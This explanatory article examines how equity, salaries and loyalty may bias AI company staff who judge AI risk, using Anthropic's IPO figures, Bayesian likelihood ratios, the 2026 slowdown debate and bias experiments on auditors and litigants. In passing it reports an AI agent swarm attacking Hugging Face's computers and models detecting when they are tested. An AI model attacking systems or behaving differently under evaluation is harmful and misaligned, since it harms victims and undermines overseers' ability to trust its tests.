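# Conflicts of interest among AI company staff who assess the risks of AI

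## Who the insiders are and what they stand to gain

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. People who work at AI companies have one when they assess the dangers of the systems their employers build. AI companies, also called labs, are here the developers of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their current employees, the insiders, know more than almost anyone else about what the newest systems can do and how they fail. They also stand to earn very large sums if the companies prosper, and a finding that a system is too dangerous to sell could cost them a good part of that money.

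### Conflict, bias and dishonesty

Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and owns shares that will rise if the model goes on sale. The engineer has a conflict of interest from the day they accept the shares, even if every test report they write is faultless. Bias is a tendency to interpret doubtful results in the convenient way, which the engineer may never notice. It is harder to detect than dishonesty, which requires writing something other than what one believes, because a biased engineer can be wholly sincere and have no hidden belief to uncover.

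Self-interest can also affect a person's choices without changing their beliefs. The same engineer might read the results correctly, report them truthfully, and then argue against delaying the launch because a delay would be expensive. Better evidence would not help, since the engineer already has the facts right.

Pointing out a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation. Judges who own shares in a company step aside from its lawsuits, and nobody takes this as an admission of wrongdoing. Anthropic has taken a similar precaution. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a trust that elects most of Anthropic's board and whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". That condition makes sense only if money can affect judgement, or at least appear to.

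### Salary, equity and vesting

Salaries are the smaller part of what insiders stand to gain. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. A salary gives employees a reason to keep their jobs and stay on good terms with the people who control those jobs, but it does not grow with the company's value.

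AI company staff can gain from equity, a share in the company given as pay. It usually comes either as options, the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, or as restricted stock units, a promise of shares to someone who stays long enough. Equity becomes the employee's own on a schedule, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early forfeit the part that has not vested. Stock pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026).

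Many companies make new staff wait before any of their equity vests, usually 12 months. OpenAI cut its wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, a change that Fortune (2025) attributed to competition for talent. Anthropic's wait is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in 2026 after four months there. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore left with no Anthropic equity, though he still held some in OpenAI, his previous employer.

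People can keep a financial stake in a company after they leave it. In August 2026 OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Former employees still gain from a rise in the share price unless they sold all their shares, and readers of their public statements usually cannot tell whether they did.

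### What Anthropic's public offering put at stake

The most exact figures come from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). According to the final prospectus, the company had promised staff about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the offering price, those shares were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

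That average overstates what staff will receive. They must pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, which reduces the total by about $5.2 billion, and taxes will reduce it by far more. Over a third of the pool, worth about $85 billion at the offering price, is restricted stock units. None of these had vested by 19 November, and employees must stay at the company to receive them.

Holdings also varied widely around the average. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million each (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). The broadcaster CNBC gave a more cautious figure of 400 or more. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees had passed $10 million and nearly everyone had passed $1 million (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s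 record IPO*). If so, at least 2,500 people, close to half the staff, held less than a quarter of the average. These are estimates from a model, because the prospectus does not break the awards down by person.

This wealth depends closely on the share price. The pool averages roughly 528,000 shares per employee, so each dollar change in the price moves the average holding by about $528,000, which is a year's base salary for a senior engineer. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third day of trading. That fall cut the average holding by more than $12 million on paper.

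Staff also cannot quickly sell all their stock and become neutral. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). Most holders face restrictions for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year.

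Safety work can cost a company money, so the conflict of interest is real. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against theft of its models had delayed the training of a frontier model by more than a month, and that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue, as EconoTimes also reported. Ordinary employees have little power over such decisions, while the seven co-founders have a great deal. Each co-founder held about $19.9 billion in shares at the offering price, and a company they own together casts 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Other employees receive a special class of stock that can vote on only a few limited questions. A safety tester has no say over company strategy but may have a large say over whether a worrying test result reaches the people who decide.

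Many at Anthropic plan to give much of this money away. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. The co-founders have promised 80% of their equity, though Canelakes found that the company describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Donors still have a reason to want a high share price, because a fall would reduce the value of both the shares they pledge and those the company adds. An employee who hopes to pay for vaccines may find it harder to recommend a costly delay than one who plans to spend the money on themselves, because the delay would seem to harm the people who need the vaccines.

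Anthropic's managers evidently worry about the effect of money on recruits. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) about an interview question on how it would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another candidate, writing anonymously online, recalled admitting that they would not welcome this, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question is a weak filter because anyone who has prepared for the interview can guess the right reply, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

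### Interests other than money

An insider who sold every share would still have reasons to think well of the company. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed and surveyed people with expertise for its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024). Some of them warned that employees may come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them rather than because they have heard better arguments. The organisation acknowledges that colleagues can also change a person's mind for good reasons. The two kinds of change look the same to outsiders and may look the same to the employee.

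Jobs at these companies carry prestige and give researchers things they cannot easily get elsewhere, including stronger models, more computing power and unusually able colleagues. Researchers who resign lose that access immediately. Someone who has spent ten years building a technology also has an obvious wish to believe that it is good for the world, and changing how staff are paid would not remove that wish.

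Some of these interests favour emphasising danger. A safety researcher's budget and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Describing a product as enormously powerful, even destructive, may help to sell it, and Coxon felt the need to insist when resigning that AI developers' warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Knowing that speakers have a stake, as with the chief executives who called for a slowdown in 2026, is therefore not enough to tell whether it encourages them to exaggerate danger or play it down.

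### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Safety staff work to make AI systems less dangerous, through research, testing or policy. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Others write the rules for when a company may release a model, or guard the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Capabilities staff work to make the systems more powerful, for example by training larger models on more data or finding more efficient designs.

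Many employees do neither. Of the roughly 600 jobs Anthropic was advertising in autumn 2026, about 120 were in sales, around twice as many as in AI research and engineering. 80,000 Hours believes that most jobs at such companies mainly help the company succeed and so speed up the arrival of more powerful AI.

Job titles are an imperfect guide to the effects of the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training then steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This method is widely considered an alignment technique, and it has helped to control models, but it also made them much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Safety staff are also paid in much the same form as their colleagues, since these companies usually offer equity whatever the role. But safety staff are employed to assess danger, so other people rely more directly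 on their judgement.

### What "risk" covers, and why anyone asks insiders

The risks of AI range from harms it already causes, such as false medical advice or help with fraud, to human extinction caused by AI systems that escape human control. In between are attacks on computer networks, weapons that an unskilled person could not have made alone, and the theft of a powerful model by criminals or a hostile state. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could cause human extinction by the end of the decade.

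An insider's stake in the answer matters more for extreme risks, such as human extinction, than for risks such as fraud. Outsiders can count cases of fraud and compare the count with what a company claims. There are no cases of human extinction to count, so an estimate of that risk rests on theory, experiments with present models and the assessor's judgement, which a stake in the answer can bias.

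The case for asking insiders despite their stake is that they include most of the people who have seen the evidence at first hand. They work with models before release, and with some that never reach the general public. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defence, on safety grounds. Insiders also learn of accidents that never make the news, and may know whether a launch date changed because of a failed test or despite one. Coxon described models that recognise when someone is testing them as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outsiders may read about this months later, in a published evaluation of a model that the company has already replaced.

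### Three separate questions

Disputes about AI company staff tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether insiders' stake biases their beliefs about risk, which is a psychological question that experiments can help answer. The second is whether other people give insiders' statements less weight because of that stake, and whether they should. The answer depends on how likely an insider would have been to make the same statement if it were false. The third is whether a given person's job at an AI company makes a catastrophe less likely, which depends on what the work does and on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done it anyway.

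Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A security engineer with $40 million in company shares might become more certain than the evidence allows that the next model will be harmless. Nobody should rely on this engineer's opinion of the model, but if the engineer's job is to close the gaps through which a thief could copy it, that work may well reduce risk. A researcher at the same company might turn down the shares and estimate the danger as fairly as anyone could, but work on a project that makes training cheaper and brings a dangerous model forward by three months.

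## When a speaker's stake is a reason to doubt the claim

If an insider would say that a new model's risk is low whatever the risk actually was, then that statement, even a sincere one, is worthless as evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a listener can learn from a statement. It is the probability of hearing a statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. The listener expresses their present belief as odds and multiplies:

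odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks the risk is equally likely to be low or high. Insiders say "the risk is low" with probability 0.9 when it is low. When it is high, they still say so with probability 0.6, because their stake draws many of them towards the convenient conclusion. Hearing the claim multiplies the listener's odds that the risk is low by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises their belief that it is low from 50% to 60%.

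A speaker with nothing to gain might say "the risk is low" with probability 0.8 when it is low and 0.2 when it is high. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the claim raises a listener's belief that the risk is low from 50% to 80%. The insider is more accurate when the model is safe, but the listener doesn't know whether it is safe, and so needs a speaker who would have said something different if it were not.

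With these invented numbers, the biased reassurance is still weak evidence of safety, even after discounting. It would be evidence of danger only if the ratio fell below 1, which would mean that insiders reassured the public more often when the risk was high than when it was low. A listener who hears "it's safe" from a shareholder and concludes that it must be dangerous has overcorrected for the shareholder's bias.

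Ignorance also lowers the likelihood ratio. An outsider with no access to the model, who gives the right answer 55% of the time whether the claim is true or false, has a ratio of about 1.2 and moves belief only from 50% to 55%. The biased insider's statement is stronger evidence than that, so a disinterested speaker deserves more trust only if they also know enough.

### Statements against interest

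The same insider's warnings are stronger evidence than their reassurances. If insiders always call the risk either low or high, they call it high with probability 0.4 when it is high and 0.1 when it is low. A warning is therefore four times as likely when the risk is high, the same ratio as for the disinterested speaker.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if risk is low | Probability if risk is high | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it |
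|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: "the risk is low" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% that it is low |
| Disinterested: "the risk is low" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% that it is low |
| Insider: "the risk is high" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 80% that it is high |
| Disinterested: "the risk is high" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 80% that it is high |

American federal courts normally refuse to hear what an absent person said outside the courtroom. They make an exception for what lawyers call a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

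In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named AI companies as a source of danger, after authoritarian governments. Amodei called this "somewhat awkward to say" for someone in that position, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But awkwardness does a speaker little harm, and a company known for caution may gain customers and recruits from its leader's candour. A statement counts as against interest only if the speaker loses something by making it, as employees do when they resign in protest and give up unvested equity.

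### Why a hundred colleagues are not a hundred witnesses

People with the same shares, managers and friends at work do not err independently. When one of them is mistaken, the others are more likely to be mistaken too, so a hundred reassurances from colleagues are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Suppose one insider's reassurance raises a listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to one. If a hundred insiders erred independently, the listener could multiply 1.5 by itself a hundred times, which gives odds of about 400 million billion to one.

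Suppose we change the example so that, when the risk is high, there is an even chance that pressure to reassure is strong throughout the company. Under strong pressure each employee says "the risk is low" with probability 0.9, and under weak pressure with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so a single reassurance has the same ratio as before, 1.5. A second colleague who agrees raises the combined ratio to 1.8 and belief to 64%. A hundred raise the ratio to 2 and belief to 67%, and a thousand would add nothing more. The listener can then be sure that the pressure is not weak, but employees under strong pressure at a company with a dangerous model are just as likely to say "the risk is low" as employees at a company with a safe one. One disinterested speaker with a ratio of 4 provides stronger evidence than all of these employees combined.

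The same limit applies to warnings. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted on a personal blog by Reece, 2026). The signatories work for competing companies, so they do not all gain from the same share price, but they can have ties other than money. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that worried insiders mean what they say and still sees little reason to believe them. Karpf writes that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around blogs about reasoning and the dangers of AI. That is an exaggeration, but many signatories probably learned their arguments from the same few writers. If so, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how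 much evidence supports the warning.

### Testimony and argument

This arithmetic doesn't apply to claims that listeners can check for themselves. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who paid its author, and a rival laboratory can repeat a published experiment. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is an ad hominem fallacy. Karpf's remark about the Rationalists likewise bears only on how many independent witnesses there are, not on whether their arguments are sound.

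A stake can still affect which experiments the public hears about. A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the two most reassuring results misleads its readers without reporting anything false. Nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on a model it has not released.

Most public statements about risk mix claims that readers can check with claims they must take on trust. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development. It first described an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack, so readers could compare Amodei's account with another. Amodei then predicted that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Readers could not check that prediction,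 so they had to decide how far to trust Amodei, whose stake is relevant to that decision.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar distinction about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted him as a witness to what people there commonly think, but not as an authority on whether humanity would survive the next five years. Marcus thinks such fears are absurd, but he defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about how long he worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Even if those charges had been true, they would have affected only the parts of Coxon's case that rest on his word.

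### Which way the stake pushes

The worked example assumed that insiders gain by playing risk down. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the case for this before the present boom, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Yampolskiy argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. They fear that one concession could lead to costly safety requirements, lost competitiveness, a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or an outright ban. Yampolskiy compared them to the tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and the oil companies, which rejected concern about the climate "despite knowing better".

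Those precedents show dishonesty more than bias, since the companies concealed what they knew. But Yampolskiy's list of causes includes honest biases, such as optimism about one's own prospects and a preference for evidence that fits existing beliefs. Yampolskiy also expected industry to resist regulation, but by 2026 the heads of the two best-known labs were asking for regulation.

Other critics think that insiders exaggerate, and have suggested several motives. One is advertising, on the reasoning that AI powerful enough to kill everyone must be powerful enough to do office work. In a June 2026 policy essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", a claim that could impress buyers as well as alarm governments. The motive makes sense only if such warnings attract more customers than they frighten away.

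Another suggested motive is distraction. Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves data centres and AI weapons out of the discussion while executives grow rich. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls human extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. This charge concerns what the public talks about, so it could be true even if extinction is a real danger. Extinction could still be a convenient subject for a company that would rather not discuss its military contracts.

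The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which a company takes control of the officials who are supposed to police it. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. In AI, the fear is that safety rules only the largest labs can afford to follow would shut out small companies and those that give their models away. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to reject all regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A company can exploit a real danger as well as a false alarm to get rules that suit it.

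A listener who doesn't know whether a stake leads insiders to exaggerate risk or play it down can average the two possibilities. For example, if insiders who tend to exaggerate warn with probability 0.9 when the risk is high and 0.6 when it is low, their warning raises a listener's belief in high risk from 50% to only 60%. If insiders who tend to play risk down warn with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, their warning raises it to 80%. A listener who thinks the two tendencies equally likely should expect a warning with probability 0.65 when the risk is high and 0.35 when it is low, so a warning should raise their belief to 65%. A warning is therefore still evidence when the direction of the bias is unknown, though considerably weaker evidence than a warning from insiders known to play risk down.

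The same person may have a stake in overstating some risks and understating others. A chief executive can gain by describing near-future AI as immensely powerful and the model currently on sale as well controlled. It is therefore safer to ask how a speaker's stake might bias a particular claim than to label the speaker an alarmist or an apologist.

### The calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026

Amodei published the September essay on Saturday the 12th, shortly after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's reasons included the Hugging Face attack and the increasing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety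 standards and limits on the rate of progress, for which they would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the idea that weekend.

President Trump replied that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI was pleasing only China. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump meant this as a criticism of the executives' business sense, but it is also evidence in their favour, because people seldom ask for rules that could ruin them unless they believe there is a reason. That evidence is weaker if the rules would not be ruinous.

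David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the motives behind the warnings. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested there was a "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

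People who dismissed the danger also had stakes. Jensen Huang, who called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Trump presides over an economy that owes much of its recent growth to AI. If a stake is enough to discredit Amodei's warnings, it is enough to discredit these reassurances too, especially since a commercial interest in fast growth gives people a clearer reason to reassure than to warn.

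Sacks also made an argument that holds up regardless of his own interests. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were building the technology, but to stop asking for a suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel". In a Bloomberg interview, he said that making a product safe is a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. But a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), reports that he would accept narrow rules on transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent.

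Two weeks later, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. The reporter suggested political influence before the midterm elections and money from the coming share listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

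The report's most specific critic was Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. Shoker said that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, and pointed to military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". Military use is indeed missing from the risks Amodei lists early in the September essay, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. But Amodei had written in January that AI in the hands of authoritarian governments "terrifies me", and the September argument relied on a cyberattack that had already happened. Shoker's criticism is good evidence that the companies prefer to discuss some dangers over others, but it has little bearing on the size of the dangers they do discuss.

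### Do experts outside the companies agree?

In October the blogger Scott Alexander published the fullest defence of the warnings, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false". His first reason is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. He also cites the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company.

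This is the right kind of test, because if owning shares in AI companies produced the warnings, people without shares should be less worried. The survey also partly answers Karpf, since 1,580 researchers from large conferences are a far broader group than one intellectual movement.

However, Alexander's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He says outsiders are "just as" concerned as company staff, but he doesn't compare the survey with a similar figure for staff. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so his case shows that someone can stay worried after leaving the industry, but not that he became worried outside it. And a 10% chance of catastrophe at some point is a much weaker claim than Amodei's about the next 6 to 12 months. The outside experts support the view that the danger is serious, but listeners still depend largely on insiders for the more urgent claims.

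### Does an early belief rule out later bias?

Alexander's next reply is that the leaders held these views long before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligent machines. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept bringing up how the company could raise money and win.

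This record shows that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell shares. He acquired his stake in 2021, so it cannot have caused a belief recorded in 2013. The coordination he proposed in 2026 also closely resembles what Hedley proposed in 2017.

Someone who believed a claim before having a stake in it may still be biased by the stake later. A doctor may believe in a drug before buying shares in its manufacturer, but owning the shares can lead the doctor to excuse a disappointing trial and keep believing in the drug. Similarly, an executive whose worry about AI has become part of the company's identity might hold on to that worry after the evidence for it had weakened.

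Amodei's financial stake could also have biased his view of the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says he helped to found Anthropic because a careful company could set an example that others would copy, and so make AI safer than if the company did not exist. He adds that this works better for the leading company, but concedes "a real tension" because being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei had no financial reason to want any of this to be true in 2013, but by the time of the November essay he had a co-founder's stake in the company.

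Timing raises a similar doubt. Amodei reasonably argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. But Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023, and a pause would have kept it behind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's change of mind fits both the growing danger and the company's interest, so we can't tell from it which one moved him. Suspicion can also be too easy here, since Musk's support for a slowdown could be put down to a wish to catch up and Amodei's to a wish to stay ahead. An explanation that would fit any company's support is not evidence against a particular one.

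### Would the plot make commercial sense?

Alexander's remaining reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Some events that autumn support him. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered how slower data-centre construction would affect demand for chips and building materials. Anthropic was also badly placed to capture its regulator, because the Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. The November essay asks for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, requiring testing and auditing and limiting how far AI may speed up its own development.

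But the call to slow down may not have hurt Anthropic much. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every competitor slows at once, the leader keeps its lead. The warnings also didn't keep investors away from Anthropic's share offering two months later. If the call did Anthropic little harm, it deserves only part of the extra trust due to a statement against interest.

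The reply also works better against a charge of conspiracy than against a charge of bias. The absurdity of the plan is a reason to doubt that anyone is conspiring, but bias doesn't require a plan. An executive can sincerely both fear AI and believe that his own company should lead its development, without noticing how well the two beliefs fit together.

Sacks's challenge to slow down and ask for nothing in return comes closer to distinguishing sincere claims from convenient ones, because a company that slowed alone would lose business. An executive who cared only about profit would refuse, but a sincere one might also refuse if less careful rivals would then take the lead, so refusing would not prove bad faith. Accepting would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's pause in training is an example, and how strong that evidence is depends on how long the pause lasts and how much it costs the company.

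## Experiments on self-interested judgement in other professions

Researchers can test whether a stake biases honest people by assigning stakes at random. If some participants work for the buyer of a company and others for the seller, the two groups start out alike, so any later difference in what they privately think the company is worth must come from the role. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1990s on law students, accountants and volunteers, usually with only a few dollars at stake.

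### Taking sides in a lawsuit

In one series of experiments, pairs of students acted as plaintiff and defendant and tried to settle an invented claim for damages after a road accident. Both students read the same case file, and both had a reason to judge the case objectively because a trial would cost them money. Plaintiffs still predicted a larger award than defendants did and thought a larger settlement was fair. The more biased a pair's judgements were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

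In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when people learned which side they were on. Those who knew before reading the case file reached deadlock more often than those who found out afterwards. Both groups had the same incentives when they bargained, so bargaining tactics cannot explain the difference. The people who already knew their side had evidently, while reading, given more weight to the facts that helped them. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results.

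Legal training does not seem to prevent self-serving judgements of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, summarise earlier research in which lawyers and law students who took on a client also made such judgements. They studied 468 students at twelve American law schools to find out whether people who dislike ambiguity are more prone to them.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that asking litigants to consider the weaknesses of their own case reduced this bias and helped the parties to settle. An AI company could similarly have its testers write down why a reassuring result might be wrong before they sign it off.

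### Auditors and hired appraisers

Auditors are a closer comparison than litigants, because their job is to be impartial and the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors also had to say what the right figures would be, and their answers differed in the same direction, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

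Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the cause was slight too. There was no real client, nobody would ask the auditors to justify their judgements, and their only tie to the company was a line of text. They also had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

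The second experiment measured private belief more directly. It put 112 volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then they gave the experimenter a private valuation, which no client would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the average from a panel of eight professors. That average was $14 million. The bonus gave agents a reason to report their real estimate, even if they had slanted their advice to suit their clients.

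The agents' private valuations of the company still favored the side they represented, averaging $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, those guesses account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

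A third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, paid every agent a flat $9, so that no agent gained from the client's success. The sellers' agents' estimates were still $5.2 million higher. Agents could also bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors'. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet and 25% were that close.

Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias. The rewards were tiny, and larger ones might have made people work harder. But extra effort corrects a bias only when people know its direction and size, and these agents badly underestimated how biased they were.

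The form of the agents' pay made no clear difference to their private valuations either. In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains and some the hope of future business, and all three groups' valuations favoured their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that being answerable to a partisan influenced belief more than money did. They suggest that people who argue a case for pay can tell themselves they did it for the money and keep their own opinion, while people who argue out of loyalty lack that excuse and may come to believe the case to avoid feeling like hypocrites. If this is right, taking away an AI researcher's shares would leave much of the bias in place. The evidence is thin, though. The experiment divided 56 agents between two sides and three kinds of pay, with about nine people in each combination, and the sums were a few dollars.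 An experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect of money, and we can infer very little from it about the effect of $40 million.

The usual explanation for all these results is that people search for and weigh evidence selectively without noticing. They think of arguments for their own side more easily, and once they have rehearsed those arguments, they still recall them readily when they need to be neutral. Their judgement can also shift gradually. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals so often fail to see how far a conflict has compromised them. In two experiments with 331 participants, Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues, in *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, found that a client's interests could affect what business valuators thought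 a company was worth. One remedy is to change who pays the assessor, which researchers have tried with environmental auditors in India.

### What happens when advisers admit the conflict

Most professions deal with conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them, on the assumption that listeners will then discount what they hear by the right amount. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which grew out of work with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested this assumption on 147 students using jars of coins.

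Some of the students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were listeners, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Listeners always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the listener guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the listener guessed too high, and listeners in one of these groups read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the advice. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

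| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

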